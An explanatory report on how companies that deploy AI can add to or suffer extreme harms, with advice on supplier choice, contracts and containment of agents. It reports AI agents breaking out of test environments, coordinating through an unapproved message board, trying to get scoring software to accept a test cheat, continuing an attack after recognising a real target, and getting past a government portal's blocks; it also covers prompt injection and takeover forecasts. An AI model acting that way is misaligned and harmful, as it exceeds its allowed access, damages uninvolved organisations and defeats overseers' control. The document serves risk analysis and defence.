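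In their written comments, experts assigned responsibility differently depending on the risk. For cyberattacks, one held deployers primarily responsible because they manage the access keys, run the networks and respond to incidents. Another thought that when a call centre replaces staff with chatbots, the call centre, not the chatbot's maker, should look after those workers. A third warned that companies can buy a model with effective safeguards against overreliance and then not use those safeguards. By contrast, an expert who compared AI with social media wanted the emphasis on "upstream" actors, because the platforms had been the best place to stop misinformation.

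Saeri and colleagues go further than these ratings and argue that action by deployers and end users would come too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the most severe harms. This is their own inference, as they didn't ask the experts how well any measure would work. They reason that one model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so a safeguard in the model can reduce many risks at once. A deployer acts only after the model exists, and only within its own systems.

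The argument is convincing for a biological weapon. Careful AI policies at every supermarket would not stop a terrorist from getting help from a model. The argument is weaker for an attack on infrastructure, because the target is the deployer's own network. A power company that keeps AI agents away from its control systems, and can run those systems by hand, may prevent a regional blackout whatever the model's developer did.

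Saeri and colleagues see a possible strength in shared responsibility, because several actors can each add a layer of defence in case another fails. They also see a danger that everyone will say someone else is responsible. They therefore argue that developers and governments should keep the primary responsibility, and that others should add protection without replacing them. Competition weakens that arrangement, since a developer that slows down for safety bears the losses itself while society at large gets the benefit. The developer also has reasons to lobby governments for weaker rules.

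The experts rated information, finance and national security the most vulnerable of 14 sectors. Disinformation and loss of privacy are the main concerns in information, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing. In finance, the experts pointed to fraud, security flaws and failures of AI systems, any of which could spread through markets. Health care scored high for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI. Hotels and restaurants, manufacturing, farming and entertainment scored lower, with medians of 2 to 3, although they too are exposed to job losses and other broad economic effects.

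These categories are too coarse for some of the companies that matter most. Saeri and colleagues grouped utilities with wholesale and retail trade, transport and warehousing, so a company that supplies drinking water received the same rating as a clothing shop. One expert made a similar complaint about the sector that combined hotels and restaurants with civil society organisations, recalling that the 2022 cyberattack on the International Committee of the Red Cross had exposed the personal data of more than 515,000 vulnerable people. The harm a company could pass on to others depends more on what its systems control and who relies on them than on its sector.

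## How can a company that only uses AI add to an extreme risk or suffer from one?

A company that builds no AI can still contribute to a very large harm. It may give an AI agent control of something important, rely on the same model as the rest of its industry, or secure its systems so poorly that an intruder can use them to reach others. A few companies sell materials that a weapon-maker needs, and every paying customer helps to finance the next model. In 2026, AI agents broke into organisations that had merely put a website or an online service on the internet. Those break-ins are evidence for parts of these routes, although none was an extreme event.

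### Agents with credentials and authority

Suppose a power company uses an AI agent to schedule repairs, and at first gives it access only to the maintenance calendar. Approving every shutdown by hand is slow, so a manager later lets the agent switch equipment off by itself. The agent might then make a mistake, follow an instruction that an outsider has hidden in a document, or pursue its task in a way nobody intended. Any of these could now disconnect a substation. The harm would become extreme only if the fault reached many substations, got past protective equipment that works independently of the agent, and lasted until hospitals and water pumps ran out of backup power.

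The early steps are common. In ITPro's *AI risk decoded*, Dom Selvon, chief technology officer of Valliance, warns that companies give agents real credentials and authority and then have them read emails, documents and websites that anyone can write to. Attackers can hide instructions in this material, which security specialists call indirect prompt injection. Selvon cites EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have let such an attack leak a company's data.

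In IBM's 2026 survey, nearly half of the AI executives said that agents already start and carry out actions in their workflows. This figure doesn't measure how much authority companies give agents or how many agents can operate anything that could injure people. For example, a bank whose agents file meeting notes counts the same as one whose agents move money.

The later steps, from one wrong action to a regional disaster, are inference, and for most companies they are implausible. A travel agency's agent, for example, could at worst put the agency out of business and ruin many people's holidays. Far fewer steps separate a wrong action from a regional disaster at a grid operator or a payment network, where the outcome depends mainly on whether something other than the agent limits what the equipment will do.

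### Weak security that helps an intruder spread

A break-in at one company often gives the intruder something to use against the next, such as a password, computing power or a trusted channel to customers. The 2017 attack that shut down Maersk's computers worked this way, without AI. The attackers first took over the update system of a small Ukrainian maker of accounting software, whose customers then installed the malicious code. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at about $10 billion, a figure Tom Bossert later confirmed to Wired. The threshold for an extreme event, damage in the hundreds of billions, is at least twenty times higher.

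In 2026 AI agents supplied the intrusion themselves. The table lists the cases with the fullest public record.

| Affected organisation | Developer of the model | Breach | Who noticed first | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Three organisations | Anthropic | From April | Anthropic, in a review of old tests | 30 July |
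| Three companies | Google | May | Irregular, the testing firm, which told Google in late July | By 18 September |
| Services Australia (Medicare portal) | OpenAI | 19 June | OpenAI, in a review of old runs | 24 September |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform on which developers share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, on computers that should have had no open connection to the internet. The agents found a way out and attacked Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, investigated at OpenAI's request. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), they found that about 1,200 agents exchanged about 70,000 messages on a message board the agents had improvised inside OpenAI's systems, and that about 700 of them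 took part in the attack.

The agents gained nothing by breaking into Hugging Face. According to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found a way to cheat on the test within four hours and then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept the cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that software worked. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's own version of the software didn't check for what the agents were trying to hide, so the break-in could not have raised their scores. A company can usually guess which criminals might want its data, but Hugging Face could hardly have guessed that AI agents would attack it to learn how a test was scored.

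The intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI adds that they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform, and it checked that its own software packages were clean. This was the most important finding for everyone else, because many companies download and run what Hugging Face hosts. An altered package could have spread the attack to them, as the accounting software did in 2017.

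Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, and the company disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Forlini reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's security staff received an alert on 19 July and traced the attack to their own agents a day later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs that OpenAI missed, and OpenAI says one of its teams had seen an agent using the message board and the internet in late May.

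Some of the flaws the agents exploited were previously unknown, so Hugging Face had no fix to install for them. But it could have limited how far an intruder could get from one compromised server, and reacted faster to the agents, which spread over a weekend. It has since tightened its internal controls and arranged for serious alerts to reach a staff member within minutes on any day.

Other people's carelessness also helped the attack. The agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had publicly exposed. They also got into four accounts on four other services, and used one to relay traffic and another to store data, as OpenAI (2026) reported in an update to its first disclosure. The owners of these accounts had no part in OpenAI's test. Their case is the best-documented example from 2026 of how one party's weak security can add to a harm that falls on others.

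### Companies breached during Irregular's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The security firm Irregular ran the test environment, which was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two firms. Anthropic had told the models that it was not connected, so they treated the organisations as part of the exercise, at least at first. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real.

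The most serious case exposed credentials and a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen there to get further into the company's infrastructure. The third organisation lost control of an internet-facing application after a model scanned about 9,000 possible targets.

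Anthropic found the incidents on 24 July and contacted the organisations three days later, at least three months after the earliest breach. Neither of the two it reached immediately had noticed a breach. These organisations could have done more to protect themselves than Hugging Face could, because the models mostly relied on basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. An ordinary criminal could have used the same weaknesses and would not have told the victims.

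Google's Gemini got into three companies during tests by the same firm. It guessed a password in one case and found credentials left in public view in the others, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Meta had already disclosed a breach from these tests. According to Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, Google says that Gemini stopped each time when it reached a real company and that none of the three was harmed. The companies are unnamed, so outsiders have only Google's account of this.

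### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, OpenAI had given an internal agent a research task on medical spending rather than a hacking test. The agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent found a way in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents laid before parliament to reconstruct what followed.

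The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach caused more anger than the damage did. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but didn't email Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and staff found it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without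 the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

Services Australia could have retired the old portal or protected it better. After the breach, the responsible minister asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer platform. The agency could also have monitored the portal more closely, which would have helped far more than reading the inbox a day earlier.

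This case may be the most instructive of the four for companies that use AI. An insurer, a drug company or a newspaper could easily give its own agent the same research task. OpenAI's agent ran without the usual safeguards of a public product, so a customer's agent would probably be less likely to break in. If it did, the customer would be the source of an intrusion into a public body and might not know it.

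The table lists only some of the incidents. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations around the world about security incidents involving its agents. It has also given notice faster at least once. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that the company alerted the state of New South Wales to a later incident within 48 hours.

### Were these incidents warnings?

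The break-ins took little data, even compared with ordinary cybercrime. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists earlier Australian breaches for comparison, including one at MediSecure, an electronic prescription service. That breach exposed the personal and health information of about 12.9 million people and eventually forced the company into administration. It was a disaster for MediSecure and its customers, but far from an extreme event.

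OpenAI nevertheless calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" for the world, because agents got around technical controls, cooperated through unapproved channels and took dangerous actions that no human had directed. It also delayed some of its training as a result, which makes the statement more credible. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, thinks this might be the last such warning.

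Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a more capable group of misaligned agents could take over large parts of the internet within six to twelve months and hold on to them, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*, by Rai, summarises the September 2026 essay in which he makes this prediction. Such a takeover would meet the financial threshold for an extreme event. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, says current systems can't yet do damage on the scale that may become possible in the coming years, but he expects that major incidents could start in 2027 if security doesn't improve.

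Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that stronger security controls alone would prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

Security specialists interviewed by ITPro are less alarmed. Daryl Flack of Avella Security warns against treating demonstrations under controlled conditions as evidence that AI is about to operate at scale beyond human control. Mark Molyneux of Commvault, which sells data recovery, points out that an agent can't simply decide to launch a nuclear weapon, because physical barriers stand between the instruction and the launch. Flack's warning applies less well to tests that did not stay within controlled conditions. Molyneux's point is strong for weapons but weaker for payments or hospital records, where changing the data is enough to cause harm.

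Anthropic also sees its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, and says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler took a middle position after the first two disclosures. Its *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* argues that two cases in nine days don't establish an industry pattern, but that the risk is no longer hypothetical. The disclosures by Google and Meta are weaker evidence of a pattern than their number suggests, because their incidents and Anthropic's all resulted from Irregular's faulty set-up. The Medicare breach is stronger evidence, because it had a different cause and began with a harmless task.

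The incidents are good evidence that agents can get into real organisations, spread within them and go unnoticed for weeks. But we can't infer much about the damage that would follow, because no agent tried to destroy anything or shut anything down. Amodei's forecast would come true only if agents became much more capable and defences failed in many places at once. The forecast has a date, so readers will be able to judge it by September 2027.

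### One fault in many systems

Many hospitals, banks and power companies may run agents on the same model. Each may test the model for its own purposes and find the risk acceptable. But if the supplier releases a faulty update, or an attacker finds an input that misleads every copy, all the customers would have the same problem on the same day. When one hospital or bank fails, the nearest hospital or a rival bank can normally take over some of its work, but in this case they would have failed too.

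Suppose that each of ten hospitals has a 1% chance of losing its AI system on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is 0.01 to the power of ten, or one in a hundred billion billion. If all ten depend on one model and fail only when it fails, the chance is 1%. In both cases, the ten hospitals average 0.1 failures a day in total, and a hospital that looks only at its own record would see no difference.

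The best precedent is a failure of ordinary software in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals in many countries at once. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than two hours, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

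In the incidents of 2026, Irregular's tests led to breaches by models from four developers, so competing organisations shared a weakness through a supplier. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to an open model on its own computers. If an attack hit thousands of companies on the same day, those without such a substitute could all be without AI help at the same time.

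The claim that a general-purpose model would fail in the same way across hospitals, banks and power grids is still an inference. Companies connect models to different data and tools, which may limit a shared fault. A common supplier can also correct an error for everyone at once. A day without payments would be very expensive but fall well short of an extreme event. The danger grows if the failure lasts for weeks, or if staff have forgotten how to do the work without AI.

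### Selling what a weapon-maker needs

This route concerns few companies, and they don't have to use AI themselves. A person who wants to make a biological weapon gets advice from a model, then orders synthetic DNA or laboratory work from a supplier that doesn't carefully check the buyer or the order. The buyer still has to turn the purchase into a working pathogen, keep the project secret and release the pathogen. If the buyer managed all of this, a single sale could lead to mass death.

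In 2018 virologists at the University of Alberta reported that they had reconstructed horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments bought from a commercial supplier. They were experts with a lawful purpose and a proper laboratory, so their work doesn't show that a novice could do the same.

AI's contribution to this risk is mostly inferred. The drug-design system described by Hendrycks and colleagues proposed toxic substances but did not make them. If models make design and planning easier, more people may reach the stage at which they need a supplier. Suppliers of DNA, chemicals and contract laboratory work would then have to catch a larger number of dangerous orders. Aum Shinrikyo's failures suggest that most such buyers would still fail. But a single success could be enough to cause extreme harm, so a DNA supplier's influence over the risk is far out of proportion to its size.

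### Paying for the next model

Customers' fees help a frontier developer buy computing power and hire researchers, and investors put in more money when sales grow. The developer uses this money to train a more capable model, which may have dangerous capabilities that the last one lacked. Every paying customer contributes to this funding, but holding one customer partly responsible for a later catastrophe requires assuming that the model would have appeared later, or not at all, without that customer's money.

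A single company's spending has a tiny effect on AI development. A firm that spends $1 million a year with a developer whose revenue is $20 billion supplies $1 of every $20,000 the developer earns. If the firm leaves, the developer can raise slightly more from investors, and a rival developer probably gets the firm's money. All customers together have a much larger effect, because without their demand investors would have much less reason to pay for data centres.

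Some of the money also pays for safety. OpenAI said in October that it was spending more than $500,000 a day, about $180 million a year, to search its records for incidents like the one in Australia. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the share of the company's computing power used for alignment had risen to a "low double-digit percentage". Most of the computing power therefore still goes to other work, and a customer can't tell what its own fees support.

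Customers may have more influence through what they ask for. If large companies mainly want agents that work for days without supervision, developers have a commercial reason to build them, and the same ability would help an agent sustain a long attack. Developers would also have a reason to build agents that stop and ask if buyers insisted on them.

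## What can a company that uses AI do, and how much does it help?

A company that uses AI can choose its suppliers carefully, put conditions in its contracts, and limit what its own AI agents can do. It has the most control over its agents, because it decides which accounts and machines they can reach. It has far less influence over how a developer trains and tests the next model, and some of the worst risks begin during that work.

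### What a buyer can read about a supplier

When Watkins and Weissbeck gave their advice on choosing suppliers in 2023, buyers had little information to base a choice on. Developers now publish much more. They usually release a system card with each new model, which describes the tests they ran, the risks they found and the safeguards they added. The largest developers also publish safety frameworks, which are policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Outside groups such as METR also publish their own evaluations.

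Buyers should check the system card to see what the developer tested, because they can learn little from a chatbot's results about an agent that can edit a company's work orders. They should also look in the developer's safety framework for measurable thresholds, a body with clear authority to stop a release, and an audit by someone the developer doesn't control. Some frameworks lack these, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). OpenAI's leaders, for example, can override its internal safety advisory group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

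The institute is an American non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Twice a year it asks independent experts to grade AI developers. For the summer edition, seven reviewers judged nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. The table leaves out two of the areas, current harms and information sharing. "Existential safety" covers a developer's plans for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

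| Developer | Overall | Score (A = 4.0) | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | D- | F |
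| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

The gap between the top three companies and the bottom three is large enough to guide a purchase. The 0.38-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is a weaker guide, because outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers agreed. Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential.

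The grades also describe developers rather than products, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that they don't certify how safely a model performs in production. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the year's break-ins became public. The four developers with the highest grades, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, were also the four that later disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations, so a buyer relying on the grades alone would have had no warning. These four publish more about their tests than the others do, and a more secretive developer may have had similar incidents that it never found or reported, so we can't conclude that developers with good grades behave worse.

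The index partly reflects the institute's own aims. One indicator rewards companies for endorsing a 2025 call, which the institute organised, to prohibit the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists agree that it can be safe. Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the index doesn't suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases open models, which users can download and modify, and a developer can't monitor a model that runs on somebody else's computers. The objection is therefore fair for safeguards that depend on such monitoring, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has yet to publish a full safety framework.

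Companies that buy AI agents often have little safety information to review. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index of 30 leading agents and reports that developers share plenty about what their agents can do but withhold evidence about safety. Only four of the 30 agents have their own safety documents, and developers disclose any safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of the 13 most autonomous agents, according to *Study: Only 4 of 30 Leading AI Agents Publish Agent-Specific Safety Documents* (2026).

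The choice of model still matters. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in how leading models behave as agents, with open models doing worst. This is a drawback for a company that plans to keep an open model as an emergency substitute, as Hugging Face did in July.

Independent evaluations would be the best evidence, but only a handful of small groups, mostly non-profits, do them. Nobody has settled who should pay these groups or how much access they should have, according to a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). A buyer should therefore check whether the developer paid for an evaluation and whether the developer could have stopped the evaluator from publishing it.

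### What to put in a contract

A buyer can use a contract to get information that the public doesn't have. *Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton Call for A.I. Safeguards* (2026), an Observer article by an adviser, says large customers should require independent test results relevant to their intended use, access to evidence after an incident, corrective action when agreed controls fail, and the right to suspend the system while the supplier fixes it. In *AI as a global catastrophic risk*, Kumar, an executive at the consultancy CyXcel, also recommends requiring documentation of training data and security controls, and clear accountability for failures.

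An incident-notice clause has to be specific, or a warning may arrive months late in a public inbox, as OpenAI's did after the Medicare breach. A useful clause would set a deadline in hours, name a contact who is on duty at night, and cover incidents in the supplier's own research and testing as well as in the product. A two-day deadline is realistic, since OpenAI has already given notice that quickly in New South Wales. But such a clause protects only customers, and an agent can break into an organisation that has never dealt with its developer.

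Exit rights let a customer end the contract without penalty, take its data and records, and keep using the old model while it switches suppliers. A customer could also insist on the right to leave if the supplier weakens its safety framework. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached a danger threshold. A customer that objected would have had reason to leave all four, but the other developers in the index have lower grades.

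A supplier can also be forced to stop providing a service. In June 2026, within days of the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. NDTV reports that the government lifted the order on 30 June, about two and a half weeks later, though it describes the order as a ban on releasing the related Mythos model to foreigners. No contract with Anthropic could have prevented this, so affected customers needed another way to do the work.

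### What a customer can't audit

Watkins and Weissbeck also want buyers to keep auditing their suppliers' development practices. Few customers could do this at a frontier developer, because they see the finished product and its documents but not the training runs, the models the developer uses internally, or the experiments it doesn't publish. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were running inside OpenAI, so an audit of the product OpenAI sells would have missed them.

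The Future of Life Institute, which specialises in this work, has the same difficulty. It can't verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. It also can't assess how much they invest in protecting their trained models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. A retailer's purchasing department is unlikely to find out more. The department can realistically check how the supplier handles its data, whether the product's access settings work, and whether the supplier keeps to the contract. These checks are worthwhile, but they do almost nothing about a dangerous capability still in development.

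### Starting from the worst case

Watkins and Weissbeck recommend an AI ethics policy as a starting point for a company's internal procedures. Reid Blackman, a former philosophy professor who advises large companies, used to recommend a similar approach but now considers it broken. In People Managing People's *Why Traditional AI Risk Frameworks Are Breaking Down*, he says that large companies usually need one to two years to pass such a policy, and that the fastest he has seen took nine months. One client adopted a thorough policy on generative AI and was still explaining it to its departments when AI agents made it out of date. Principles also give staff little guidance. Blackman expects a company's executives would give contradictory answers if asked what fair AI looks like.

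Blackman now starts with the worst outcomes, as he explains in his book *The Ethical Nightmare Challenge*. A team asks what its AI nightmares are, what resources it has to avoid them, and how to train people to use those resources. When a company is buying an AI system, the team would include someone from the department that will use it, a data scientist, and colleagues from legal, risk or compliance. Ideally, someone from the supplier would join too, so that both sides agree on who provides which safeguard. A single project team can begin without waiting for the board. Blackman notes that engineers have long worked this way, for example when they look for all the ways an aircraft could break.

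Extreme risks require the team to think about people outside the company. Blackman discusses ethical, reputational and legal nightmares, such as a hiring process that systematically fails to interview women over forty. A team could answer his questions honestly without ever considering a blackout in a neighboring region. Kumar suggests that boards also ask "What are the consequences if everyone does?", which would raise the danger of a whole industry depending on one model.

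A team also can't foresee every attacker, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed, so it is safer to start with the loss, such as ten substations without power, and work backwards through everything that could cause it. Blackman sells his method, and in the interview he supports it with clients' reactions, not with evidence that companies using it have fewer accidents. His method is still a better guide to extreme risks than a general ethics policy, because it makes the team name a disaster and somebody responsible for preventing it.

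### Controls on a company's own agents

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks. According to Observer, they want organisations that develop, test or only deploy such systems to adopt strong containment immediately.

In a company, containment starts with permissions. Each agent should have its own account, with access only to what its task requires. A mistake, a hidden instruction or a misaligned goal can then do only as much damage as the account allows. The company has to enforce this limit with software or equipment outside the agent, because the agent may misread or ignore a limit that is only written in its instructions. The Observer's adviser would extend permissions only for tasks that somebody independent has tested, and require more testing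 where a failure could do more harm.

A person should approve in advance any AI action that is very hard or impossible to undo, such as deleting the only copy of a record, sending money abroad or cutting power to a hospital. *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, recommends deciding for every task whether a human must approve each decision or only supervise and step in when necessary. It also recommends giving each AI system a documented human owner, "not a committee", who answers for its failures.

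Human approval is not fully reliable, and presenting AI as an employee may make it less so. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard et al., 2026) describes a study of more than 1,200 managers. When the researchers presented AI as an employee, the managers identified 18% fewer errors and held individual people less accountable for them. Suppose an approver normally catches 80 of every 100 dangerous requests. If the same effect applied, the approver would catch about 66 and miss 34 instead of 20. RAND's advice to "onboard AI like a new hire" may therefore weaken the accountability that RAND wants.

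Approval also becomes less reliable as the number of requests grows. An approver who receives 200 requests a day and spends two minutes on each has almost seven hours of work, and will probably start to approve them without reading. Companies should require approval only for the few actions they can't reverse, and use fixed limits for the rest.

Companies also need records that the agent can't change. The Observer's adviser draws a comparison with Barings, a British bank that collapsed in 1995 after its trader Nick Leeson hid losses of about £827 million. Leeson ran both the bank's trading in Singapore and the office that recorded and settled his trades. Internal auditors had flagged the weakness a year earlier, but management was slow to act. An agent that can edit the only record of its own actions is in a similar position. Independent logs won't stop a harmful action, but if somebody reads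 them, they can shorten an intrusion from months to hours.

Finally, a company has to be able to switch an agent off and keep working. In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, NIST, the American standards agency, asks organisations to have a way to override or deactivate AI systems that behave in unintended ways, to assign people to do it, and to plan for failures of AI supplied by others. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets out how an organisation should manage AI, and outside auditors can certify companies against it. The certificate confirms that a company has a management system, but the company has to hold a drill to find out whether its staff can still do the work by hand. In the drill, it revokes the agent's credentials and times how long the work takes.

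### An electricity company that wants agents to schedule maintenance

Suppose a regional electricity company wants AI agents to plan its maintenance. The agents would read inspection reports, weather forecasts and crew rosters, then propose when to take each line or transformer out of service. They could make the grid safer. In August 2003, a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario, partly because a power company had not kept trees away from its lines. Better maintenance might have prevented it, so refusing to use agents could also be risky.

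The company's team begins with the worst outcomes. The agents might take several power lines out of service in the same week. Each outage would be harmless by itself, but if a storm then brought down another line, the remaining ones could overload. An intruder might hide an instruction in a contractor's report and use an agent to reach the switching equipment. The agents might record overdue repairs as finished, so that equipment deteriorates unnoticed for years. Or the model might fail at every power company in the area on a day when they all need to plan storm repairs.

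To prevent the second outcome, the company sends the agents copies of grid data through a device that physically lets data out of the control network but not in. The agents write their proposals into a separate scheduling system and have no credentials for switching equipment. Conventional software then checks whether the grid could survive losing any one additional line or transformer, a test that grid operators already use. An engineer approves each outage. The protective relays, which automatically disconnect faulty equipment, work independently of the agents.

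The company also sends inspectors to check a sample of the repairs the agents recorded as finished. Twice a year, it switches the agents off for a week and has its planners do the work.

| Measure | Extreme risk it reduces | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| No connection from agents to switching equipment | Widespread blackout through an agent's error, a hidden instruction or loss of control | An intruder who gets in another way |
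| Separate software check and engineer's approval | Blackout that spreads after badly timed maintenance | Mistakes in data that the agents and the check share |
| Independent logs and site inspections | Gradual decay of the grid, intrusions that spread to other companies | Damage before somebody notices |
| Manual planning, with regular drills | Long blackout after one model fails at many companies | Slower repairs during the failure |
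| Incident notice and exit rights | Long exposure to a fault that the supplier knows about | Faults that the supplier hasn't found |

A 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity grid, which did not involve AI, provides good evidence that it helps to have staff who can operate systems manually. In December of that year, intruders used stolen credentials to open circuit breakers at three electricity distributors, cutting off about 225,000 customers. Crews went to the substations and restored power by hand within hours. The companies' control systems took much longer to recover, so the blackout could have lasted far longer without people who knew how to work manually.

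These controls could remove most of the extra danger that the company's own agents create, with a modest loss of speed. They would reduce the total risk from AI-assisted attacks by less, because attackers could still enter through an engineer's laptop or an equipment supplier. Even a very large blackout usually falls short of an extreme event. The joint American and Canadian inquiry into the 2003 blackout cited estimates of $4 billion to $10 billion for the U.S. cost, at most a tenth of $100 billion. The extreme case is an outage that covers a large area and lasts for weeks, and manual operation is the most direct measure against it.

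These measures don't make an engineered pandemic less likely, because someone who wants a model's help to build a pathogen can get it without touching the electricity company's systems. They also don't prevent loss of control inside a developer's laboratory, where a model may run for months before any customer can use it. The electricity company could only limit the consequences, by making sure that an escaped system could not switch off its grid. The Delphi researchers judged that deployers act too late or on too small a scale, which is convincing for these two risks.

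### How many companies take these steps

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* covers 600 organisations that had suffered a breach. Of these, 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of that group had no proper access controls for AI. Across the whole study, 63% had no AI governance policy or were still writing one. Surveys like this give only a rough picture, because organisations that have suffered a breach probably have weaker security than average, and the 97% comes from fewer than 80 of them.

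In IBM's 2026 survey of AI executives, the best performers were nearly four times as likely as the others to say they could quickly pause an AI system. Even if all of the best performers said they could, at most slightly more than a quarter of the others did. The share that could actually do it may be lower, because executives were describing their own companies and a drill might show that some were wrong.

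In the experience of the adviser writing in the Observer, a more basic problem is that companies don't agree on what proper oversight of agents involves or what counts as an AI incident. Two companies could both report "human oversight" even if an engineer approves every outage at one and a manager reads a monthly summary at the other.

### Can buyers move the market?

Kumar claims that "procurement decisions can shape market incentives more powerfully than regulation alone". A single customer can't do this, because even one spending $50 million a year provides less than 0.1% of the revenue of a developer that earns $65 billion. A hundred such customers provide $5 billion, or about 7.7%. Losing them all would hurt the developer, but if its revenue is doubling every year, growth would make up the loss in about six weeks.

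Customers are more likely to get what they ask for when it costs the developer little. Notifying customers of an incident within two days costs very little, so even a few large customers may get a developer to agree to it. Delaying a new model by three months could cost billions and let a rival get ahead, so even a hundred customers would probably fail to get a delay, especially if they had no safer supplier to switch to. Purchasing power is therefore more useful for getting disclosure and better controls in the product than for slowing the development of dangerous capabilities.

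Cases where developers changed their conduct mostly fit this pattern. In March 2023, after criticism from software developers who used its models, OpenAI stopped training by default on data customers sent through its API. This was a real concession, but it concerned privacy and made the models easier to sell. Public grading may also have had some influence. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, called five leading developers' participation in the Future of Life Institute's survey a win for transparency. Five of nine developers took part in 2026, but xAI stopped, so developers can evidently withdraw from voluntary disclosure when they like.

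Kumar gives no example of customers persuading a developer to delay or withhold a dangerous model. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The timing suggests that the law was at least partly responsible for one of the year's main improvements.

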